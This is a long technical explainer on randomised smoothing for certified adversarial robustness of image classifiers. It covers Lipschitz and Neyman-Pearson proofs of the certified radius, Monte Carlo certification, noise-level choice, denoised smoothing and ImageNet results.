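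Prach and Lampert tested the effect of more data by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They kept the total computation constant by making more passes through the smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less. Certified accuracy also rose with more data on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although it levelled off on MNIST as it approached 100%.

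If accuracy rose from 62% with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by 5 points per doubling, it would reach 95% at about 5 million pictures. The gains may shrink before then. Adding a million artificially generated pictures is more than four doublings, which would give about 84% at that rate, but the best result Prach and Lampert cite for a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and this much extra data is 78.1%. They suggest that the lower quality of generated pictures may be part of the reason. In their own experiments, the gains also shrank when they added pictures without making the network larger.

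## How averaging over noise makes any classifier Lipschitz

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one by taking a vote. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the existing network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The existing network is the base classifier f, and the new one is the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

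Here ε is a list of n independent normal random numbers, one per pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level, which is the same for every image. Earlier researchers had tried similar votes as a defence without proving anything about them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) named the method and proved its standard guarantee.

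Let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns class c on a noisy copy of x. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", 6% "dog" and 4% something else, then p_cat is 0.90 and g returns "cat". Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so practitioners estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. The proofs below treat them as known.

These probabilities are the scores of g, and they change slowly as x moves. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. The base classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each class, and p_c is the share of the cloud that lies in region c. Moving x moves the cloud. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the shares can't change much, however jagged the regions are.

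The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For the colour photograph with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, while the certified radius in the example below is 1.16.

### A step in one dimension

Suppose an "image" is a single number, and f returns class A when it is 0 or more and class B otherwise. As a function of x, the indicator of class A is a step from 0 to 1, which has no Lipschitz constant. A noisy copy x + ε belongs to class A when ε is at least −x, so

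p_A(x) = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most a. With σ = 0.5, this probability is 0.02 at x = −1, 0.16 at −0.5, 0.50 at 0, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 1. The step has become an S-shaped curve, steepest at 0, where its slope is

1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/σ.

For σ = 0.5 the slope there is 0.80, so moving x by 0.1 changes the probability by at most 0.08. Doubling the noise level halves the slope.

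A more erratic base classifier doesn't give a steeper curve. If f switched class every 0.01, the noise would cover hundreds of narrow stripes, and p_A would stay very close to 0.5 everywhere. In any number of dimensions, the steepest curve comes from a base classifier with a single step.

### The bound for any base classifier

The general proof differentiates the Gaussian density instead of the classifier, so it works even if f is discontinuous. Let h be any function from images to numbers between 0 and 1. To apply the proof to a class c, we choose the h that is 1 where f returns c and 0 elsewhere. Let p(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the noise ε.

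1. Written as an integral, p(x) = ∫ h(t) ψ(t − x) dt, where ψ is the density of the noise and t runs over all noisy images. The variable x appears only inside ψ, which is smooth.
2. The density ψ(t − x) is proportional to exp(−‖t − x‖²/(2σ²)), so its gradient with respect to x is ψ(t − x)(t − x)/σ². The gradient of p is therefore E[h(x + ε) ε]/σ², where E denotes the average over the noise.
3. Take a direction u of length 1. The component of the noise along u is a normal number with standard deviation σ, whichever direction u is. Writing it as σZ, where Z is a standard normal number, gives a slope of E[h(x + ε) Z]/σ in that direction.
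4. The average of Z is 0, so subtracting ½ from h changes nothing. The slope is also E[(h(x + ε) − ½) Z]/σ.
5. The size of h − ½ is at most ½, so the slope is at most E|Z|/(2σ). Since E|Z| = √(2/π), this equals 1/(σ√(2π)).

Every smoothed probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.399/σ. The smoothed one-dimensional step reaches this value, so no smaller constant holds for all base classifiers. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, layers or weights. For ResNet50, the product of the layer norms gave a bound of roughly 10⁴², while smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.80 on each score. Smoothing also shrinks the margin, because probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a meaningful comparison uses certified radii.

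*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a constant twice as large, √(2/π), for σ = 1. Its proof is the same but omits step 4, so it bounds the size of h by 1 instead of the size of h − ½ by ½. The resulting constant is valid but larger than necessary.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that the smoothed function has an even smaller Lipschitz constant if the base function can't jump. If the base function h has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the steepest smoothed curve comes from a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. At the middle of the ramp, the smoothed slope equals the probability that the noisy input lands on the ramp. For σ = 0.5, this slope is 0.68, compared with 0.80 for a step. The improvement is small unless the base function already changes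 slowly over distances comparable to σ.

### A first certified radius

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class at x and p_B the probability of the runner-up. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower the first by at most 0.399‖δ‖/σ and raise any other by the same amount. Class A stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < (p_A − p_B) / (2 × 0.399/σ) ≈ 1.25 σ (p_A − p_B).

The denominator has a factor of 2 where the earlier certificate had √2, because the Lipschitz constant here bounds how fast each score changes separately, not how fast the whole score vector changes.

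With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this linear bound gives a radius of 0.61. The larger constant in Salman and colleagues' lemma would give 0.31. Since p_A − p_B can't exceed 1, the linear bound can't certify a radius above 1.25σ, or 0.63 here, even if f labels every noisy copy the same way.

### Confident votes change more slowly

The linear bound assumes that a probability can always fall at the maximum rate. The S-shaped curve has that slope only where the probability is 0.5. At 0.99, its slope is 0.027/σ, about 15 times smaller. No smoothed probability can change faster than the curve does at the same value, so the radius for confident predictions is much larger than the linear bound gives.

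To use this, we apply the inverse function Φ⁻¹, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. For the step in one dimension, Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) is x/σ, a line with slope 1/σ.

Salman and colleagues prove that for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Let φ be the standard normal density, the derivative of Φ.

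1. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) in direction u is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).
2. The slope of p is E[h(x + ε) Z]/σ, as before. This time, h must also average to p over the noise.
3. Among all such functions h, the one with the largest E[h Z] is 1 where Z is largest and 0 elsewhere. If h gave some weight to a lower value of Z while leaving a higher one unused, moving that weight to the higher value would increase E[h Z] without changing the average of h.
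4. To average to p, this best h must be 1 exactly where Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Integrating z φ(z) over that range gives E[h Z] = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).
5. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. Dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) leaves 1/σ.

The proof requires p to be strictly between 0 and 1, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0 and 1. A smoothed probability reaches either value only if h is constant almost everywhere.

Levine, Singla and Feizi proved the same result in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019). They wanted to certify how an explanation method ranks the pixels of an image, which is possible because the lemma covers any function with values between 0 and 1. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the lemma to a robustness score for networks that output a list of features instead of a class.

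The certified radius follows in two lines. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any rival's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Class A stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16, nearly twice the linear radius. The formula also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so bounds estimated from samples are enough. As p_A approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. Gaussian noise can reach any point in space, so p_A = 1 would mean that f returns class A almost everywhere.

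When both probabilities are close to 0.5, the two bounds nearly agree. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the linear radius is 0.125 and the sharper radius is 0.127. Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same guarantee for small gaps, but this is true only with the constant 0.399/σ, because the constant they state gives half the radius.

### The worst base classifier

Cohen and colleagues had reached the same radius a few months earlier by identifying the base classifier for which the guarantee fails at the smallest perturbation. In the two-class case, we assume only that f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of an image x. For a given perturbation δ, how small could A's share of the noisy copies of x + δ be?

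There are now two clouds, one centred on x and one on x + δ. At a point z, the density of the second divided by the density of the first is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The worst f gives class A a region that holds a share p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. That region consists of the points where the ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is perpendicular to δ and lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

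The argument is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. A statistician must decide which of two distributions a single sample came from, with a fixed limit on the rate of one kind of error. By the lemma, the best test compares the ratio of the two densities with a threshold. Here the two distributions are the clouds, and the test is the base classifier.

Under the second cloud, the half-space has probability

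Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With two classes, A wins the vote if its probability exceeds ½, so no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can change the result. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce A's share of the votes from 99% to 63% at worst. A perturbation of length 1.16 can reduce it to 50%.

For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma twice. The least favourable region for A is the half-space described above. The most favourable region for a rival B is a half-space on the far side, in the direction of δ, which holds a share p_B of the first cloud. Its probability under the second cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the probability of A's region under the second cloud gives ‖δ‖ = R, the same radius as before.

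### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, provided that p_A + p_B ≤ 1. For any perturbation δ longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities at x, but whose smoothed version no longer returns A at x + δ. The base classifier assigns A to the first half-space, B to the second, and other classes to any space between them. This works for every direction of δ, so the perturbations that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone form an ℓ2 ball.

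For a linear base classifier with two classes, the radius R is also the exact distance to the boundary. Suppose x is on the A side, at distance d from the boundary. A noisy copy of x crosses the boundary if the noise toward the boundary exceeds d, so p_A = Φ(d/σ) and R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d. Smoothing doesn't change the predictions of such a classifier, because the noise is symmetric and so more than half of the noisy copies fall on the same side as x.

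For other base classifiers, the true robust radius can be much larger than R. In one of Cohen and colleagues' constructions, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns class B between −t and t and class A everywhere else. With t = 0.613, the interval contains 46% of a cloud centred on 0. It contains less of a cloud centred anywhere else, because a normal distribution is densest at its centre. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A for every input, and its true robust radius is infinite. But at x = 0, p_A is only 0.54, so the certified radius is 0.1. Widening the interval so that p_A approaches ½ from above makes the certified radius arbitrarily small, while the smoothed classifier still returns A for every input.

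The certificate doesn't account for this because a nearby flat boundary would also give p_A = 0.54. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) can distinguish the two cases by using the gradient of p_A at x as well as its value. A half-space has the largest possible gradient for a given p_A, so a smaller measured gradient rules out a half-space and allows a larger radius.

Suppose p_A is 0.6 and the gradient is zero. The worst arrangement has two half-spaces of the wrong class, one on each side of x, each with a probability of 0.2. Moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the radius rises from 0.25σ to about 0.68σ. This is still less than the 0.84σ that p_A = 0.8 would certify without gradient information. The paper regards this as a sign that gradient information helps fairly little, because a zero gradient at x doesn't force the wrong regions to be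 spread evenly in all directions.

### From differential privacy to the exact radius

The first guarantee for this kind of classifier came from research on privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) started from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. The method requires enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the published result. They treated the image as the database and its pixel values as the records. If small changes to the pixels barely affect the vote, an attacker can't use them to overturn it.

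In symbols, a random procedure is private at a distance ‖δ‖ if, for any two inputs that far apart or closer, the probability of any set of results under one input is at most e^β times its probability under the other, plus γ. The numbers β and γ set the strength of the guarantee. In the worst case, p_A falls from one input to the other and p_B rises, each by as much as this allows. Combining the two inequalities shows that A stays ahead if

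p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β) γ.

By a standard theorem about Gaussian noise, γ can be 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)) for any β up to 1. In the worked example, β = 1 is best. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.91 at a distance of 0.27 and 1.02 at 0.28. Since p_A is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.277.

Their system, PixelDP, can add the noise to the image or after one of the network's first layers. In the second case, a guarantee about the image also requires a known Lipschitz constant for the layers before the noise, which limits how much they can stretch a change. Adding the noise to the pixels avoids this requirement. Lecuyer and colleagues applied PixelDP to Google's Inception network on ImageNet and described it as the first certified defence they knew of that worked for networks and datasets of that size.

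Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius by measuring how different the two clouds are with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α > 1. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on the noisy images can only reduce it, so the distributions of labels differ by at most this much. Li and colleagues then prove that overturning the vote requires a divergence of at least

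−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

As long as the divergence between the clouds is below this limit, the smoothed classifier still predicts A. Any α gives a valid radius, so they use the α that gives the largest one. In the example, that α is about 1.4. The limit is then 2.55 and the clouds' divergence is 2.8‖δ‖², which stays below the limit as long as ‖δ‖ is less than about 0.95, so the radius is 0.95.

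Cohen and colleagues' proof achieves the rest of the gain by using the density ratio at every point, whereas a divergence reduces that ratio to a single number. The table gives the radius from each bound for σ = 0.5, assuming the runner-up class gets all the votes that don't go to the top class.

| p_A | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Linear Lipschitz bound | Exact radius R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
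| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

Every column uses the same classifier with a different proof, so all the gains come from better proofs. The simple linear bound does better than the Rényi bound when the vote is close, but it levels off when the vote is lopsided, which is where the larger radii are.

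### A guarantee for the smoothed classifier only

The guarantee doesn't cover the base classifier, so a system that uses the certificate has to return the result of the vote every time. The radius from the vote doesn't apply to a prediction made by running the network once on the clean image.

In Cohen and colleagues' interval example, the base classifier f returns B at the unperturbed input 0, but the smoothed classifier g returns A. If B is correct, smoothing has turned a correct prediction into an error that no perturbation of the input can undo.

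Raising σ can make the scores as smooth as one likes, but it can also make the prediction wrong. Suppose the input is again a single number, and f correctly assigns class A to the interval from −1 to 1 and class B to everything else. At x = 0, the distance to the boundary of f is 1. The certified radius is 0.96 with σ = 0.25 and 0.85 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, only 68% of the noisy copies stay in the interval, and the radius falls to 0.48. With σ = 2, only 38% stay, so the smoothed classifier wrongly returns B. Li and colleagues describe the same conflict for images. The radius in their formula grows with σ if p_A and p_B stay fixed, but more noise causes more errors and brings p_A and p_B closer together.

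For images, the base classifier must also recognise noisy pictures. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a distance of about 28, and as Cohen and colleagues explain, almost none of the noisy copies lie near the original. If a network was trained only on clean pictures, its training data included nothing like these copies, so there is no particular reason to expect it to label them correctly. If it labelled nearly all of them "frog", the smoothed classifier would be as robust, and as useless, as the program that always answers "cat". Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images.

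## Running randomised smoothing on real images

The certified radius of a smoothed classifier depends on p_A, the winning class's share of the vote, which practitioners estimate from a sample of noisy copies of the image. If the estimate is too high, the radius will be too large, so the certificate has to account for sampling error.

### Counting the votes

The later methods in this section all build on a procedure from Cohen and colleagues, which works as follows for one image with their usual settings.

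1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common label as the candidate class.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share of the vote. The probability that this bound exceeds the true share is at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

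Step 2 needs new copies because a class that came first in a small sample was probably helped by chance, and reusing the same votes would overstate its share. If step 1 picks a class that isn't the true winner, the procedure nearly always abstains, because that class has a share of at most ½ and can be returned only if the bound in step 3 fails.

That bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934. It is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. If σ is 0.5 and the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 1.145. The radius would be 1.163 if we knew that p_A was exactly 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound would be 0.976 and the radius 0.99.

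Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so the rival's share is 1 − p_A and the radius formula from the previous section reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class, so the assumption reduces the certified radius only slightly. But under this assumption, a class that leads by 45% to 30% gets no certificate.

Each run has a chance of up to α of returning a false radius, so the certified accuracies researchers report for smoothing are approximate. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that converts a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images into a lower bound of 48.0% on those images, with 99.9% confidence.

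Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of the images because the two leading classes were too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system often abstains. Even then, it will almost never return a wrong class.

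### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies vote the same way is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. The largest radius that the procedure can return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100,000)) ≈ 3.81σ.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 | Time at 1 ms per copy |
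|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 | 17 minutes |

Beyond 1,000 copies, each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. This is true even for a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose true robust radius is infinite.

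Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with a ResNet50 base classifier, or 1.1 milliseconds per noisy copy. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 64 days on one processor, so they certified 500, which takes about 15 hours. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The copies don't depend on each other, so splitting them across processors reduces the time. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 seconds per image for the same procedure on four processors.

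### Training the base classifier

The simplest way to prepare a base classifier is to train it on noisy images with the usual cross-entropy loss. Averaged over noisy copies of an image, this loss is at least minus the logarithm of the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. Reducing the loss therefore pushes up that average probability, which is a smooth substitute for the correct class's share of the vote.

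The training noise should match the noise used for certification. When Cohen and colleagues fixed the certification noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise, certified accuracy fell whether the training noise was above or below 0.5. Too little training noise seemed to reduce accuracy more than too much.

Salman and colleagues obtained better base classifiers by training on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. For each training image, their method searches within a fixed distance for the picture x′ that maximises

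−log(average over the noise of the probability that the network gives to the correct class at x′ + ε).

The network then trains on noisy copies of x′. The attack's objective averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, and minus its logarithm is 0.80. If an attack reduces the 0.001 to 0.00001, this objective stays at 0.80, because the network had already misclassified that copy. The average of the two separate losses rises from 3.5 to 5.8, although the vote hasn't changed. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximise the average of the losses and found them ineffective.

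Neither the average nor its gradient has an exact formula, so Salman and colleagues estimate them from one to eight noisy copies per image. They reuse the same noise in every step of the attack and again in the training step. The attack adds a lot of computation, since ten steps with eight copies each take 80 passes through the network before the weights change.

On CIFAR-10, their best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 58%, compared with 43% for training on noise alone. At a radius of 1, it was 38% compared with 22%. Pre-training on other data raised the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 62%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it doesn't optimise the network's predictions under noise.

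### Placing a denoiser in front

Another option is to leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser takes a noisy picture and estimates the original, which the classifier then labels. Together, the two can serve as the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so a poor denoiser can reduce the winning share but can't make a certificate false.

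Hadi Salman and others proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, so their training covers a wide range of noise levels. For denoised smoothing, a single step is enough to estimate the clean picture from the noisy copy. The denoiser and the classifier can both be existing models, with no further training.

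In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used this design on ImageNet with a 552-million-weight diffusion model and a 305-million-weight BEiT classifier, a kind of vision transformer. Together they have 33 times as many weights as ResNet50, and every noisy copy has to pass through both. A smaller version for CIFAR-10, with 137 million weights, took 14 seconds to process 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

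### Choosing the noise level

Certifying a radius r requires the classifier to assign at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies of an image to the winning class. For a radius of 1, this share is 99.997% with σ = 0.25, 97.7% with σ = 0.5 and 84% with σ = 1. More noise lowers the required share but makes the images harder to recognise.

In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a noise level of σ = 0.25 gave an accuracy of 67%, but no certified radius could exceed 0.95. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of the images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 3. No single σ is best for both small and large attacks, but if the size of the expected attack is known, one can choose the σ that gives the highest certified accuracy at that size.

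High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the σ and, as Cohen and colleagues prove, twice the certified radius. The doubled radius is less of a gain than it seems, because enlarging a perturbation by copying each of its pixels into a 2 by 2 block also doubles its ℓ2 norm.

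#### One level per image

Sun and colleagues found that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between CIFAR-10 images. A system can't choose the best σ for each image, because an attack might change the choice. If the system uses σ = 0.25 for the original image and σ = 1 for the altered one, the certificate for σ = 0.25 doesn't apply to the vote at σ = 1.

They solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. A first smoothed classifier labels the picture with a noise level, and that label can't change within the classifier's certified radius. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen level to classify the picture. The guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two radii. If the choice of σ is stable up to 1.2 and the class up to 0.9, the certified radius is 0.9. Each stage is allowed an error rate of α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α.

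The first stage always uses a noise level at least as high as any it can choose, so its own limit doesn't restrict the result. Because the first stage can use a smaller network, the time per CIFAR-10 image rose by only 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

#### One level per pixel

Hong and colleagues give each pixel value its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ turns the uneven noise back into ordinary noise, so the standard theorem applies to the rescaled perturbation:

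√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid, and its ℓ2 radius is the smallest noise level σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(p_A). For a two-pixel image with noise levels 0.5 and 1 and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1 in the first pixel alone or up to 2 in the second alone, so the ℓ2 radius is 1. Hong and colleagues also report a measure of volume, the geometric mean of the noise levels times Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is about 1.41 here. This isn't a certified radius, because a change of 1.41 in the first pixel alone falls outside the certified region.

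The noise can follow a fixed pattern with less noise in the middle of the picture, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, or a pattern that a small network generates for each image. In tests, the fixed and dataset-wide patterns changed the certified accuracy at a given ℓ2 radius only slightly, and the large gains came from the patterns generated for each image.

Those gains depend on the strong assumption that the noise stays fixed when an attacker alters the image. The generator computes the noise from the clean image, but a deployed system receives only the altered one and would have to compute the noise from that. The proof doesn't cover this case. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying that the noise level stays the same.

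The generator also adds an offset to the image, which makes the assumption more serious. It could recognise a clean picture of a cat and add a pattern reserved for cats to every noisy copy. A base classifier that responded only to the pattern would produce a nearly unanimous vote and a large radius. But an attack that made the generator add the wrong pattern would change the answer. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the trained generators do produce large offsets.

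### Results on ImageNet

Accuracy in this table counts abstentions as errors. The rows marked 2019 are of historical interest.

| Method | σ | Noisy copies | Test images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 0.25 | 100,000 | 500 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 0.5 | 100,000 | 500 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
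| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019) | best for each radius | not listed | not listed | 67% | 56% | 45% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022 method, 2025 run) | 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 (inferred) | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022 method, 2025 run) | 1 | 10,000 | 500 (inferred) | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% |
| Noise level chosen for each image (2025) | 0.5 or 1 | 10,000 | 500 (inferred) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
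| Noise generated for each pixel and image (2025) | varies | 100,000 | 500 | 65% | 62% | 58% |

The row for adversarial training comes from Hong and colleagues' comparison of methods, which doesn't list the settings used for each figure. Their row for training on noisy images combines 67% and 49% from the network with σ = 0.25 and 37% from the one with σ = 0.5, so the figures for adversarial training may also come from different networks. The three rows from Sun and colleagues were probably measured on 500 images, because all their ImageNet percentages are multiples of 0.2.

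At σ = 0.5, the share of images certified at a radius of 0.5 was 18 percentage points higher with the diffusion denoiser than with training on noisy images, using a tenth as many noisy copies of each image. The gain is well beyond sampling error, but the denoiser may not account for all of it, because it was paired with a much larger classifier than the ResNet50 trained on noisy images.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports much lower figures for a similar system, which also combined a diffusion denoiser with a large BEiT classifier and used the same noise level and number of copies. On 2,048 ImageNet images, its accuracy was 59.4% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 51.6%. The system returned a certified class for 92% of the images, so about a third of all images got a certificate for a wrong class. The differences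 of 15 and 13 points from the earlier results are too large to be chance, but may come from details such as the exact version of the classifier or the preparation of the images. Until the gap is explained, 64.4% is better read as one group's result than as what the method reliably achieves.

Choosing the noise level for each image didn't improve on the fixed level of 0.5 at the radii in the table. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.1% at a radius of 1, but these are over Multiscale, an earlier method with variable noise. Their method beat σ = 0.5 only at a radius of 2, which σ = 0.5 can't certify with 10,000 copies. At that radius, the variable level certified 17% of the images, while a fixed σ of 1 certified 24%. The method therefore lets one system cover a wide range of attack sizes, but it certifies a few percentage points fewer images wherever a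 fixed level works well.

The last row has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1, but it can't be fairly ranked with the other rows because it assumes that, during an attack, the classifier still uses the noise computed from the clean image.

### Certifying with fewer passes

For small radii, the easiest way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a share of only 84%, which a few thousand votes can usually establish. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran one of the ResNet50 base classifiers from Cohen and colleagues with 2,000 copies per image instead of 100,000. Their certified accuracy at this radius was 47.6%, compared with the earlier 46%, though on different test images. Larger radii need more copies. A radius of 1.5 requires a share of 99.87%, which takes at least 5,100 votes to establish even if they all agree.

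To reduce computation further, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that uses a single noisy copy of the image. They set up the test in advance for a chosen radius r.

1. Take a few hundred unlabelled images and find the ones that ordinary smoothing can't certify at radius r.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the highest class probability that the base classifier gives to the noisy copy.
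3. Choose a threshold that very few of the uncertified images exceed.

A new image qualifies if one noisy copy of it exceeds the threshold. The label still comes from a vote of 50 more copies, so the total is 51 forward passes instead of 2,000.

Attacked images might exceed the threshold more often than the clean ones used to set it, and the smoothing theorem limits how much more often. To keep wrong approvals below 5% under attack, their rate on the clean images must be at most

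Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

For σ = 0.5, the limit on the rate of wrong approvals is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. As a precaution, the method adds one hypothetical wrong approval to the count. With 500 images, the calculated rate therefore cannot be below 1/501, or about 0.2%, so no threshold meets the limit at a radius of 0.75.

With ResNet50 and a radius of 0.14, the single-copy test approved 48.5% of the images with a correct label, while ordinary smoothing certified 56.1%. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. The method can also run the ordinary certificate on every image the test rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this recovered the loss but took 829 passes per image on average, and ordinary smoothing took only 2.4 times as many.

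The single-copy test gives a much weaker guarantee than a certificate. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for every image, even one chosen by an attacker. The single-copy test limits wrong approvals to an average of 5% of all future images, approved or not, and it can fail far more often for a rare class or a particular image. At a radius of 0.5, the test approved 29% of the images, so the guarantee would still hold if a sixth of those approvals were wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was 0.26% of all images.

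Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the test for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the full certificate. It is poorly suited to systems where an attacker can choose the image, because the average then no longer describes the images the system receives.

### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as 0. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A few very easy images can dominate the average.

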